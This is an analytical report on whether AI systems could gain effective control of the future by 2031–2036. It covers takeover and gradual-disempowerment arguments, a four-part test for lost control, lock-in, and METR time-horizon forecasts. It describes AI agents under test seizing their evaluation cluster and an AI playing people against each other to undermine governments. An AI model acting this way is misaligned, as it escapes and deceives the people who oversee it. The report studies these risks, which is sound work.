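# Whether AI Could Gain Effective Control of the Future Within Five to Ten Years

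## The question, the argument and the basic terms

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens on Earth, and that people cannot stop or replace them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, describes scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The question here is whether AI systems could gain effective control of the future within five to ten years. Effective control means the power to decide large-scale outcomes even when others want something else. Counted from the end of 2026, the period ends between 2031 and 2036, though an earlier loss of control would also count.

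*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI names loss of control as one of four systemic risks that call for assessment and mitigation. According to the February report, present systems show early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August but cited the report for it, so the two documents amount to one assessment. That assessment covers the systems of 2026 and is limited evidence about those of 2031.

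### How the question acquired a near date

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control at some stage. He pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), although the machines in the novel never take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes. The statistician I. J. Good (1966) argued that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual work could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* treated that proviso as the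 central problem. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, restated the concern as six premises and assigned a probability to each. In 2023 many leading AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027 and, in one of its two endings, take over.

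The dates have changed more than the argument. Carlsmith chose "by 2070" as a reminder that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. In February 2023 Paul Christiano, who co-invented the method of training chatbots on human ratings, introduced a talk on the subject as "a little bit on the crazier end" (Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*). In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of AI takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano (2026)) contains the full lectures. Days later he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk had gone from hypothetical, at some point in the future, to severe over the next six to twelve months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast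 With Paul Christiano*, remarked that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

Progress in the systems explains much of the change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the best language models of 2019 as barely coherent. By early 2023 the best models answered general questions fluently, but did little better than random guessing on a test of hard science questions. Two years later the best models outscored experts with doctoral training on that test. The paper concludes that there is "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. This record is good evidence that capable AI may come sooner than people once assumed. It is much weaker evidence about when, or whether, people will lose control of such AI, because several other things would also have to happen.

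### What the systems are and how developers train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Most frontier models are at their core language models, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers first train the model on large amounts of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the fragment that came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text, but it has no particular tendency to be helpful.

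Training by reward, or reinforcement learning, comes afterwards. The model produces an answer, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped to invent, the scores are based on people's ratings. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the result, so developers can train on vast numbers of problems without human ratings.

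The grader scores what a model does and can entirely miss why the model does it. A model that has learned to do what its developers want earns the same reward as one that has learned to do whatever scores well, as long as both give the same answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made this point at the Toronto lectures, where he said that producing answers people like is different from pursuing the goals they intended.

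An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. Misalignment comes in degrees, and a chatbot that flatters its users is a mild case. Michael Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, describes a severe case, in which an agent learns to maximise its long-term reward. Cohen argues that such an agent has an incentive to secure complete control over that reward, if it can confidently do so, and that this requires blocking human control. How closely AI systems trained in practice resemble this agent is an empirical question.

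An AI agent is a system that pursues an objective over many steps instead of answering once. In current practice, software passes a task to a model, carries out the action the model proposes (such as a web search, a command or an email), returns the result to the model and repeats the cycle. Carlsmith adds two properties that matter for control. The agent plans using a model of the world, and it has strategic awareness, which means that this model represents with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people. A chess program has neither property in the relevant sense, however well it plays.

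### Levels of capability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary in how much they require, so a forecast date means little without the forecaster's definition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the term for systems that can automate most of the tasks humans perform, which, read literally, includes physical work such as plumbing.

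Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI of any design that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy without any of them being superintelligent, and a superintelligence still confined to its laboratory would not yet be transformative.

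Researchers also measure progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, often 50%. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human; the model may need only minutes. In the slides of *Lecture 2*, the researcher Owain Evans places counting the words in a passage low on this scale, followed by finding facts on the web, simple software engineering and sophisticated software engineering. Evans gives a doubling time of seven months and says models could plausibly complete month-long computer tasks by 2031.

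Small changes in the doubling time matter a good deal. Going from a horizon of one hour to a working month of about 160 hours takes a little over seven doublings, which would take somewhat more than four years at seven months each, or about two and a half years at four months each. A month-long horizon on self-contained computer tasks would still not show that a model can do a month of anyone's job, since much of a job consists of unclear instructions, other people and results that nobody can score.

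### The argument

The case that AI will gain effective control within the window has five premises:

1. AI that can do nearly all expert cognitive work arrives within the window.
2. It then improves quickly beyond human level.
3. Such systems could obtain and hold the means of control.
4. They seek control, or people hand it to them.
5. People neither prevent this nor reverse it.

Premise 1 sets a higher bar than the argument needs. Carlsmith requires only that systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. A system might do this and still be poor at much other expert work. The higher bar is useful in practice because it is closer to the milestones whose dates forecasters try to predict.

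Good's mechanism, now usually called recursive self-improvement, is the main support for premise 2. In *The Problem*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI can surpass human ability. Their example is Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. This shows that AI can move past human level quickly, but it is weaker evidence about speed in other fields, because Go has fixed rules, an exact score and unlimited practice at almost no cost. Even *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which forecasts that AI will drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, acknowledges that progress may be less explosive in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

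Even if the systems are by then far cleverer than people, they would not necessarily have the means of control (computers, money, weapons, human cooperation), so the argument needs premise 3. A popular argument infers control from intelligence, on the grounds that humans are cleverer than chimpanzees and the fate of the chimpanzees is in human hands. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but "far from airtight", since chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice and have never controlled the fate of the mice. The research group AI Impacts raises a similar difficulty: people already own software that is far superior to them at its task, and this does not generally disempower them. AI Impacts' *Scenario*, an assessment of the main arguments last revised in 2024, concludes that the risk is substantial but that no single argument is strongly compelling.

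Premise 4 covers two routes. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain effective control against human will, by force, deception or both. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence step by step as they hand work and decisions to AI, and no one seizes control. Premise 5 is that people would not stop either process in time or undo it afterwards. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) covers a lecture in which Christiano gave one reason to fear this. He said a capable system could play people with conflicting goals off against one another until the public could not tell whether AI, a company or the government was behind the crisis.

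The first three premises are enough to show that AI could gain control, which is a question about capability. Showing that it will gain control requires all five, because a system might be able to take control but have no tendency to do so, or might try and fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly lists three conditions: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment in settings that give the systems the opportunity. The dates may also differ, since AI that meets the first three premises in 2032 might lead to a loss of control that year, in 2050, or never.

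The gap between "could" and "will" can be large even for someone who finds every premise likely. Suppose a reader gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones hold. The first three together then have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, and all five about 33%. These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. Each probability must assume the earlier premises because the premises are far from independent. Very rapid improvement, for example, would make the means of control easier to obtain and leave people less time to react. A reader who judged each premise in isolation and then multiplied could end up well below the right answer.

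The five premises also do not form a single chain. The route by delegation may not need premise 2. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, another post by Mowshowitz, quotes the abstract of the paper that gave this route its name. The paper argues that even an incremental increase in capabilities, without any coordinated power-seeking, poses a substantial risk of eventual disempowerment. In its account, competition drives the process. Machines become the better or cheaper choice in almost every social function, from labour and decision-making to art and companionship, and human influence shrinks with the human role. AI at about the level of a skilled professional might be enough for that. Although the process is called gradual, Mowshowitz thinks it could take only a matter of years. Any estimate that multiplies by the probability of premise 2 will therefore miss part of the risk.

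Most disagreement among experts comes down to which premise they reject. Amadori and colleagues sort published views into three doctrines. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" accept the whole argument, at least in outline. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" agree that superintelligence may come soon and would confer overwhelming power, but expect its operators to stay in charge of it, so that a state or a company wins. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine", the most sceptical of the three, expect AI to do a large share of human work, or nearly all of it in some versions, without radically new capabilities that overturn the economic and political order. This view is a reasonable ground for doubting a takeover, but a weaker one for doubting gradual disempowerment, which begins with the same transfer of work from humans to AI.

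## What effective control means and when it counts as lost

People who put a probability on "doom" from AI often mean different events. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Two estimates can be compared only if both people have named the event and a date for it.

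*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. In extinction, no human is left alive. In an irreversible collapse, some people may survive, but civilisation permanently loses the capacity to recover. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it, though people could remain alive and even prosperous. Loss of effective control is closest to disempowerment. It is easier to argue for than extinction, because arguing for extinction also requires explaining why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt.

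### Rival definitions

In his Toronto lectures, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" in the way humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop the systems, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective, he said, as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or soon after, but his definition does not require deaths. He would regard even a takeover that everyone survived as the end of human sovereignty and self-determination.

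The comparison with present human rule sets a lower bar than it may seem to, because nobody runs the world today. Billions of people with conflicting aims shape what happens on Earth through governments, markets and wars, and a good deal of it, including earthquakes and most recessions, is beyond their control. AI systems could therefore call the shots in Christiano's sense while disagreeing among themselves and making mistakes. His test of opposition has a gap, though, because it concerns individuals, who can already do little against an army. Large numbers of people acting together have brought down governments that none of them could have brought down alone. A stricter test would be whether AI systems could prevail against the strongest joint opposition that people could realistically organise.

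*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) distinguishes two senses of power. One party has "power over" another to the extent that it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. "Power to" is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, and in the human case Bales concentrates on the capacity to build a flourishing life. Someone always loses when "power over" is illegitimate, but a party can gain "power to" without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer may grow rich from it and also leave other people more capable.

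AI systems could gain power without people losing any, because the power to achieve goals, unlike power over others, does not by its nature come at anyone's expense. Bales points out that the usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. That is a reason to expect them to seek the first kind of power. An argument for human disempowerment therefore can't assume that people lose whatever power AI systems gain. AI systems might still disempower people by taking resources they need or using their new abilities to rule, but each of these steps needs its own argument.

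Bales then names three forms human disempowerment could take. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to get food and shelter, form social connections and make a meaningful life. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and it comes in degrees. It would exclude every way of making these decisions in which humans play a central part, from a democratic vote to the whims of a dictator.

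A society could suffer one of these without the others. Bales notes that very capable AI systems would have little incentive to acquire power over people if they had no use for human labour and nothing to fear from human resistance. They could still determine the future without human involvement. In one of his scenarios, humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a galaxy-scale civilisation. Nobody takes orders from an AI or goes hungry, but people have no say in the broadest course of events. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment. Over the next ten years, the decisions that matter are all on Earth, and disenfranchisement there is the closest of his categories to a loss of effective control.

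Bales doubts that the worst will happen. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he finds that the most radical forms of disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions about the capabilities and goals of AI systems. In April 2024 he judged the arguments for those assumptions speculative. His judgement about capabilities needs checking against what has happened since, but his distinctions are useful whether or not it still holds.

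Christiano and Bales both treat control mainly as a relation between people and AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start instead from what people want to do. They criticize much of the literature for never defining control, and say it usually uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot constrain an AI system. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. The clause about foregone conclusions rules out trivial successes, since someone whose goal is for the sun to rise tomorrow will achieve it without controlling anything. Control over things in the world is not enough either, since a farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry.

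On this account control has four requirements:

- People must be able to set goals and to change them later.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues, borrowing a term from cybernetics, call requisite variety.
- The parts of the system must have goals that fit the goals of the whole.

People can lose control through a failure in any of the four, even if no rival takes it from them. For example, a government that receives late and distorted economic figures may lose control of the economy in this sense, even without AI.

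People could lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone might be enough. They might also keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, without directly controlling the AI systems that help to provide it. Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who has it and at what level, so losing it at a low level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one.

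The definition alone is too broad to answer the title question. Chin and colleagues say that the potential for loss of control, as they define it, has long existed, and even a power cut would qualify as a low-level loss. Their distinction between humans losing control and AI gaining it is more useful. For AI to gain effective control, people must stop getting their way on large matters and AI systems must start getting theirs. A world in which governments and markets had broken down and nobody was in charge would meet only the first condition. The paper also mentions the objection that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. Christiano's comparison with the present answers this well enough, since people can certainly lose whatever control they now have.

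### A four-part test

A working test can borrow from all of these accounts. It has four parts:

1. Scope: how much do the AI systems decide? Effective control requires large matters, such as the use of armed force, the supply of food and energy, and the further development of AI.
2. Conflict: when the systems' goals and people's wishes differ, which prevail?
3. Contest: can people find out what the systems have decided, challenge it and get it changed?
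4. Reversal: can people take the authority away from the systems, in time and at a cost they could bear?

AI systems have effective control when they decide large matters, prevail in conflicts over those matters, and people can neither effectively challenge them nor realistically remove them. If the systems decide these matters and prevail but people can still contest and reverse the arrangement, they have delegated authority, which can be very extensive without control being lost. Whether people can reverse the arrangement depends on the strongest opposition they could realistically organise, including governments acting together.

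Who would prevail in a conflict is hard to observe while AI systems and people pursue the same goals. The same events would follow whoever was in control, so even years of good results wouldn't settle the question. Evidence comes only from disagreements or from exercises that simulate them. People also tend to lose the powers of contest and reversal at different times. They might become unable to check individual decisions, because the decisions are too numerous and technical, well before they become unable to remove the system that makes them.

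### Hard cases

A figurehead monarch has wide legal authority but very little actual power. Bills in the United Kingdom become law only with royal assent, which no monarch has refused since 1708. A monarch who did refuse would almost certainly lose the conflict. Human officials who sign whatever AI systems give them could end up in the same position. The formal procedure would survive, but the only way to tell who was in control would be to see what happened when an official refused to sign.

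An independent central bank has less formal authority than the elected government, but it holds the real power over interest rates and can set them against ministers' wishes. Its remit is narrow, though, it publishes its decisions, and a legislature can appoint new governors or repeal the law that makes it independent. An AI system that ran monetary policy on the same terms would not have taken control from anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may retain effective decision rights, options for replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. These have to work in practice. If no human economist could any longer run the bank, the legislature's right to take it back would exist largely on paper, like the monarch's right to refuse assent.

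Suppose next that AI systems have seized one company's computers. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes a similar case in his introduction to Christiano's lectures. He says that in the episode known as the Hugging Face hack, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. In his account, the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, but the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. Even complete control of the cluster would be far too small in scope to count as effective control under the four-part test. The episode is an example of what Chin and colleagues call loss at a lower level.

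However, scope has to include consequences. If the company is the leading AI developer, and the systems on its computers design their own successors, decisions made inside one building could later settle much larger matters. An intrusion at a furniture retailer would not have that potential. What an AI's machines do is therefore a better measure of its control than how many it holds.

Control is harder to judge when AI systems could already seize power but do what people ask, so elections go ahead and ministers' decisions take effect. Bales, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, allows that one party can dominate another without ever using its power. Under the test, people remain in control if they could still retrain the systems, restrict them or shut them down, even though the systems are capable of a takeover. Otherwise, people govern only because the systems allow it, and only for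 as long as the systems' goals stay as they are.

Most armies could overthrow their governments, but nobody concludes from this that generals rule every country. A general who orders a coup needs thousands of soldiers to obey, and the coup may fail because too many refuse, so no one in the army has as much power as the army as a whole. The comparison is reassuring about AI only if copies of one model would refuse each other in the same way, which is an empirical question.

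In an AI-enabled coup, a small group of people takes power with the help of AI systems that serve it faithfully. Amadori and colleagues describe the international version in their account of the dominance doctrine, which assumes that the operators stay in charge of the AI. The first state or company to automate AI research extends its lead over rivals through recursive self-improvement. It then uses that lead to develop weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms or cyberattacks that disable an opponent's means of retaliation. With a decisive strategic advantage, it could stop every other AI programme by threat or force. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a low-probability case in which human-level AGI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic and egalitarian institutions. Carvalho thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have drawn attention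 away from such risks.

Whether control has been lost in such a coup depends on whose control is meant, as Chin and colleagues would predict. Nearly everyone has lost it, because their wishes no longer affect major decisions and they can neither contest nor reverse what the rulers decide. Humanity as a species has not, since some humans still decide, and on Bales's definition even a lone dictator leaves humanity enfranchised. AI has not gained effective control either, provided it really obeys. Counting the coup as an AI takeover would confuse two dangers that call for different precautions, because making AI more obedient reduces the risk of a takeover but does not prevent a coup and may make one easier.

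The distinction may not last long in practice. Dictators have always needed officers, police and tax collectors, who could refuse an order or change sides. A ruler who has replaced them with AI systems no longer faces that danger, but also has no one to help if the systems stop obeying. Unless the ruler can check and correct the systems' goals, this is the previous case on a smaller scale, with one person governing only as long as the systems allow it. A coup could therefore lead to AI control even if it began as a human seizure of power.

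The last case is an AI that people have freely chosen to obey. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but uses it with their consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. An AI that made most of a country's decisions on these terms could have enormous scope and prevail in most disagreements, and people would still be in control as long as they could withdraw their consent and act on the withdrawal, as players can by leaving the team.

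Consent matters less if it is permanent, because a generation that handed over authority irrevocably would be deciding for its children, who agreed to nothing. Consent is also poor evidence when the AI has shaped what people want. Bales mentions this possibility and thinks it raises much the same issues as disenfranchisement. By Chin and colleagues' definition, people who could no longer set their own goals would have lost control even if they received everything they asked for. Gradual disempowerment could well look like this to the people living through it, because each choice along the way would seem free.

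None of this shows that a loss of control would be bad. Bales largely sets that question aside, but says that a cruel dictator losing control of a society differs from the loss of democratic control. A reader could accept the test and still welcome some of the outcomes it counts as a loss.

### Three different dates

The test gives an answer for a particular year, but forecasts about AI control often give a date without making clear which event it refers to. At least three events matter. In most scenarios, the first is that AI systems become able to take effective control if they try. The second is the point of no return, after which people can no longer realistically keep or regain control. The third is that AI systems visibly rule.

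*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return. Kokotajlo was writing partly about career planning, and he reasoned that work that takes 15 years to have an effect is wasted if the chance to influence the outcome disappears in ten, even if no AI governs anything until much later. He quotes a similar remark by the philosopher Toby Ord, that people should focus on the time when they can still act. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects arrive long after the decisions that cause them.

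Kokotajlo gives three examples in which it is already too late even though no AI holds political power. In one, a superhuman AI is still confined to its laboratory, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. In another, fairly weak, specialised AIs have spread through the economy and are improving faster than safety research, and because they are profitable, political opposition to slowing down is too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but its use has damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

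These examples are not equally convincing. The laboratory case comes close to a physical deadline. The economic case describes something that people could stop but will not, and political majorities sometimes change quickly after an accident. If a large enough scandal could still reverse the situation, the point of no return has not passed. Kokotajlo also defines the date as the day on which people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, but a government that ignored them might still have options. A question about humanity as a whole needs a stricter definition, under which the date passes only when no group of people could realistically keep or recover control.

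The persuasion example implies that the point of no return could come before any AI system is able to take control, if earlier and weaker AI has already destroyed people's ability to respond to stronger AI. The three dates usually come in a particular order, but they don't have to. Kokotajlo also allows that influence might fade over several years rather than disappear on a single day, and even that this process might have already begun.

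Many published forecasts concern capability alone. *World running out of time for AI safety* (Storyboard18, January 2026) reported a warning by David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Dalrymple said that machines would probably perform most economically valuable tasks within five years, and that people faced being outcompeted in the domains essential for keeping control of civilisation. His forecast describes what machines will be able to do by about the beginning of 2031. It gives no date for a loss of control, because people may still own, regulate or switch off a machine that outperforms them.

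If extinction followed a loss of control, it would come later, and it could become unavoidable long before it was complete. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has died out, and decades might separate the two. Someone could therefore consistently expect people to lose control by 2032 and still be alive in 2040.

### Whether control could last

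A point of no return matters little if lost control is usually regained. Human regimes have always ended eventually, because rulers die, their successors want other things, and officials pursue their own interests. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would remove most of these causes. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but do not rely on superintelligence.

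The argument has three steps. First, AI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without loss. Later readers of a constitution have to guess what its drafters would have said about new cases, but they could ask a stored mind directly. Error correction would keep the copy exact, and keeping copies in many places would protect it against local accidents.

Second, an institution staffed by AI systems could keep pursuing those goals. Individual systems might drift as they learned, so the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original for important or unfamiliar decisions. It could also give several copies different information and let them argue, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different experiences.

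Third, such an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could prevent others from ending it. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber everyone else, so the institution could easily watch anyone who might build a rival institution or weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that the institution could last for at least millions of years, and that the main limits would be alien civilisations and usable resources eventually running out.

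Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman stress that their argument is about feasibility. It assumes dominance is already in place and offers no evidence that an AI system could achieve it. The second step also depends on giving AI systems the intended goals, and nobody yet knows how to do that. They suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem. They expect that misaligned AI could end up ruling the world if people keep building more capable systems without solving it, so a failure at this step would not bring back ordinary human politics.

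Holden Karnofsky's "most important century" essays relied on the idea of lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel later co-wrote, fills part of that gap, but it is still theoretical work about institutions that nobody has built.

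A lock-in lasting much less than a million years is enough for this report's purposes. *AGI and Lock-in* says that a feature of the future is locked in when real uncertainty about it gives way to a much smaller set of possibilities. Human control depends on whether the exclusion of people becomes locked in, which is easier to achieve than locking in any particular set of values. AI systems might fail to pass their goals to their successors, or fight one another for supremacy, and power might change hands many times without returning to people. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether the trajectory would hold if there were several AI institutions with conflicting values. Such rivalry would make the rulers' values less predictable, but it would help people only if some of the rivals needed them as allies.

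The same Forethought post puts the chance that an intelligence explosion begins within ten years at over one in three. It predicts that if explosive technological and industrial growth follows, many of the new mechanisms for persistence will arrive in quick succession. The one-in-three figure is one person's estimate and covers only the start of the explosion. Any lock-in would come some time later.

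### An invented timeline

Much can depend on the date chosen for the loss of control. Suppose that in 2030 a developer's newest AI systems become able to take effective control. Many thousands of copies run in data centres in several countries, they find security flaws faster than human teams can repair them, and a coordinated attempt would probably succeed. They make no attempt. Almost nobody knows about the danger because the developer's tests underestimate the systems. Engineers could still remove the danger by restricting what the systems can reach.

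Over the next four years, governments and companies hand the systems control of their power grids, logistics and most of their military maintenance. The last engineers who could run a grid by hand retire. Copies of the systems now run on computers that no government can find. At some point in 2034, the last workable plan for shutting the systems down stops being workable. No newspaper reports it, because nobody was trying to carry out the plan.

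In 2039 a parliament votes to take back its power grid from AI systems, but the systems keep running it as before. When troops set out for the control centres, their vehicles and communications stop working on the way, which shows everyone that the AI systems are in control.

| Event | Year | Within five years (by the end of 2031)? | Within ten years (by the end of 2036)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems are able to take control | 2030 | Yes | Yes |
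| The point of no return passes | 2034 | No | Yes |
| AI systems visibly rule | 2039 | No | No |

Three forecasters could predict this whole history correctly and still give three different answers to the title question, because each used a different test for when control is lost. Two of them might also argue pointlessly at the end of 2036. The one whose test was visible rule would cite working elections and courts as evidence that the fears had been wrong, and the one whose test was the point of no return would reply that the elections no longer decided anything important.

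AI can be able to take control without humans having lost it. Suppose the story changes so that in 2032 an accident exposes what the systems can do, and governments force the developer to restrict them. AI was able to take control from 2030 to 2032 but never did. Someone who had correctly predicted this capability for 2030 would still have been wrong to infer that control had been lost.

The point of no return is the best date for the loss of control, because it marks the last time at which a human decision could have changed the result. Nobody can observe it directly, so people can always claim or deny that it has passed. Such claims are more useful when they name something that people can or cannot still do. For example, "we have lost control of the power grid" is hard to check, but engineers could run a drill to test whether the grid could operate for a month without its AI systems, as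 long as they still had the authority to order one.

Christiano's claim about the next three years uses his own definition of takeover. In the invented timeline, nothing in 2030 would meet that definition. The situation in 2034 might, depending on how much the systems were deciding for themselves by then, and the events of 2039 clearly would.

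## Whether AI that does most expert work could arrive within ten years

AI cannot take control until sufficiently capable systems exist, so the earliest of the three dates depends on premise 1. No test covers nearly all expert cognitive work, so forecasters rely on narrower tests that they can repeat with each new model. Of these, they argue most about the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in March 2025.

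### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first has people with relevant expertise attempt a set of tasks and records how long they take. For the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, combined two collections of software and research problems with 66 new, shorter tasks. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

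*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *k* is 1, the odds of success are simply *h* divided by *t*, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete 80% of four-hour tasks. METR publishes both the 50% and the 80% horizon.

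The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique that reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that how long a task takes people predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, though the relationship bends noticeably between two and 30 minutes.

### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

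In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The first four figures below come from that revision, METR (2026). The last comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates as it tests new models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
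| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%, so some of the January figures are slightly too high, but the error is small compared with an increase of more than 250-fold in three years.

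Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they start from different years. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. The January revision gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole series, 131 days from 2023 onward and 89 days from 2024 onward. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. A fit that starts later follows recent progress more closely, but it uses fewer models, so a temporary spurt can look like a trend.

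METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks far longer than any in the earlier set, and some that are more open-ended. Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier series.

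### Extending the trend

If the trend continues, the time it takes to reach a longer horizon is

years needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A common target for the time horizon is a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Reaching it from Mythos Preview's 16 hours would take a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the same model's 80% horizon lower, at four hours. Starting from a more cautious three hours, reaching the target would take about 9.4 doublings. The dates below count from March 2026.

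| Doubling time | From 16 hours, at 50% success | From 3 hours, at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (late 2027) | 2.3 years (mid-2028) |
| 4 months | 2.3 years (mid-2028) | 3.1 years (spring 2029) |
| 7 months | 4.1 years (spring 2030) | 5.5 years (autumn 2031) |

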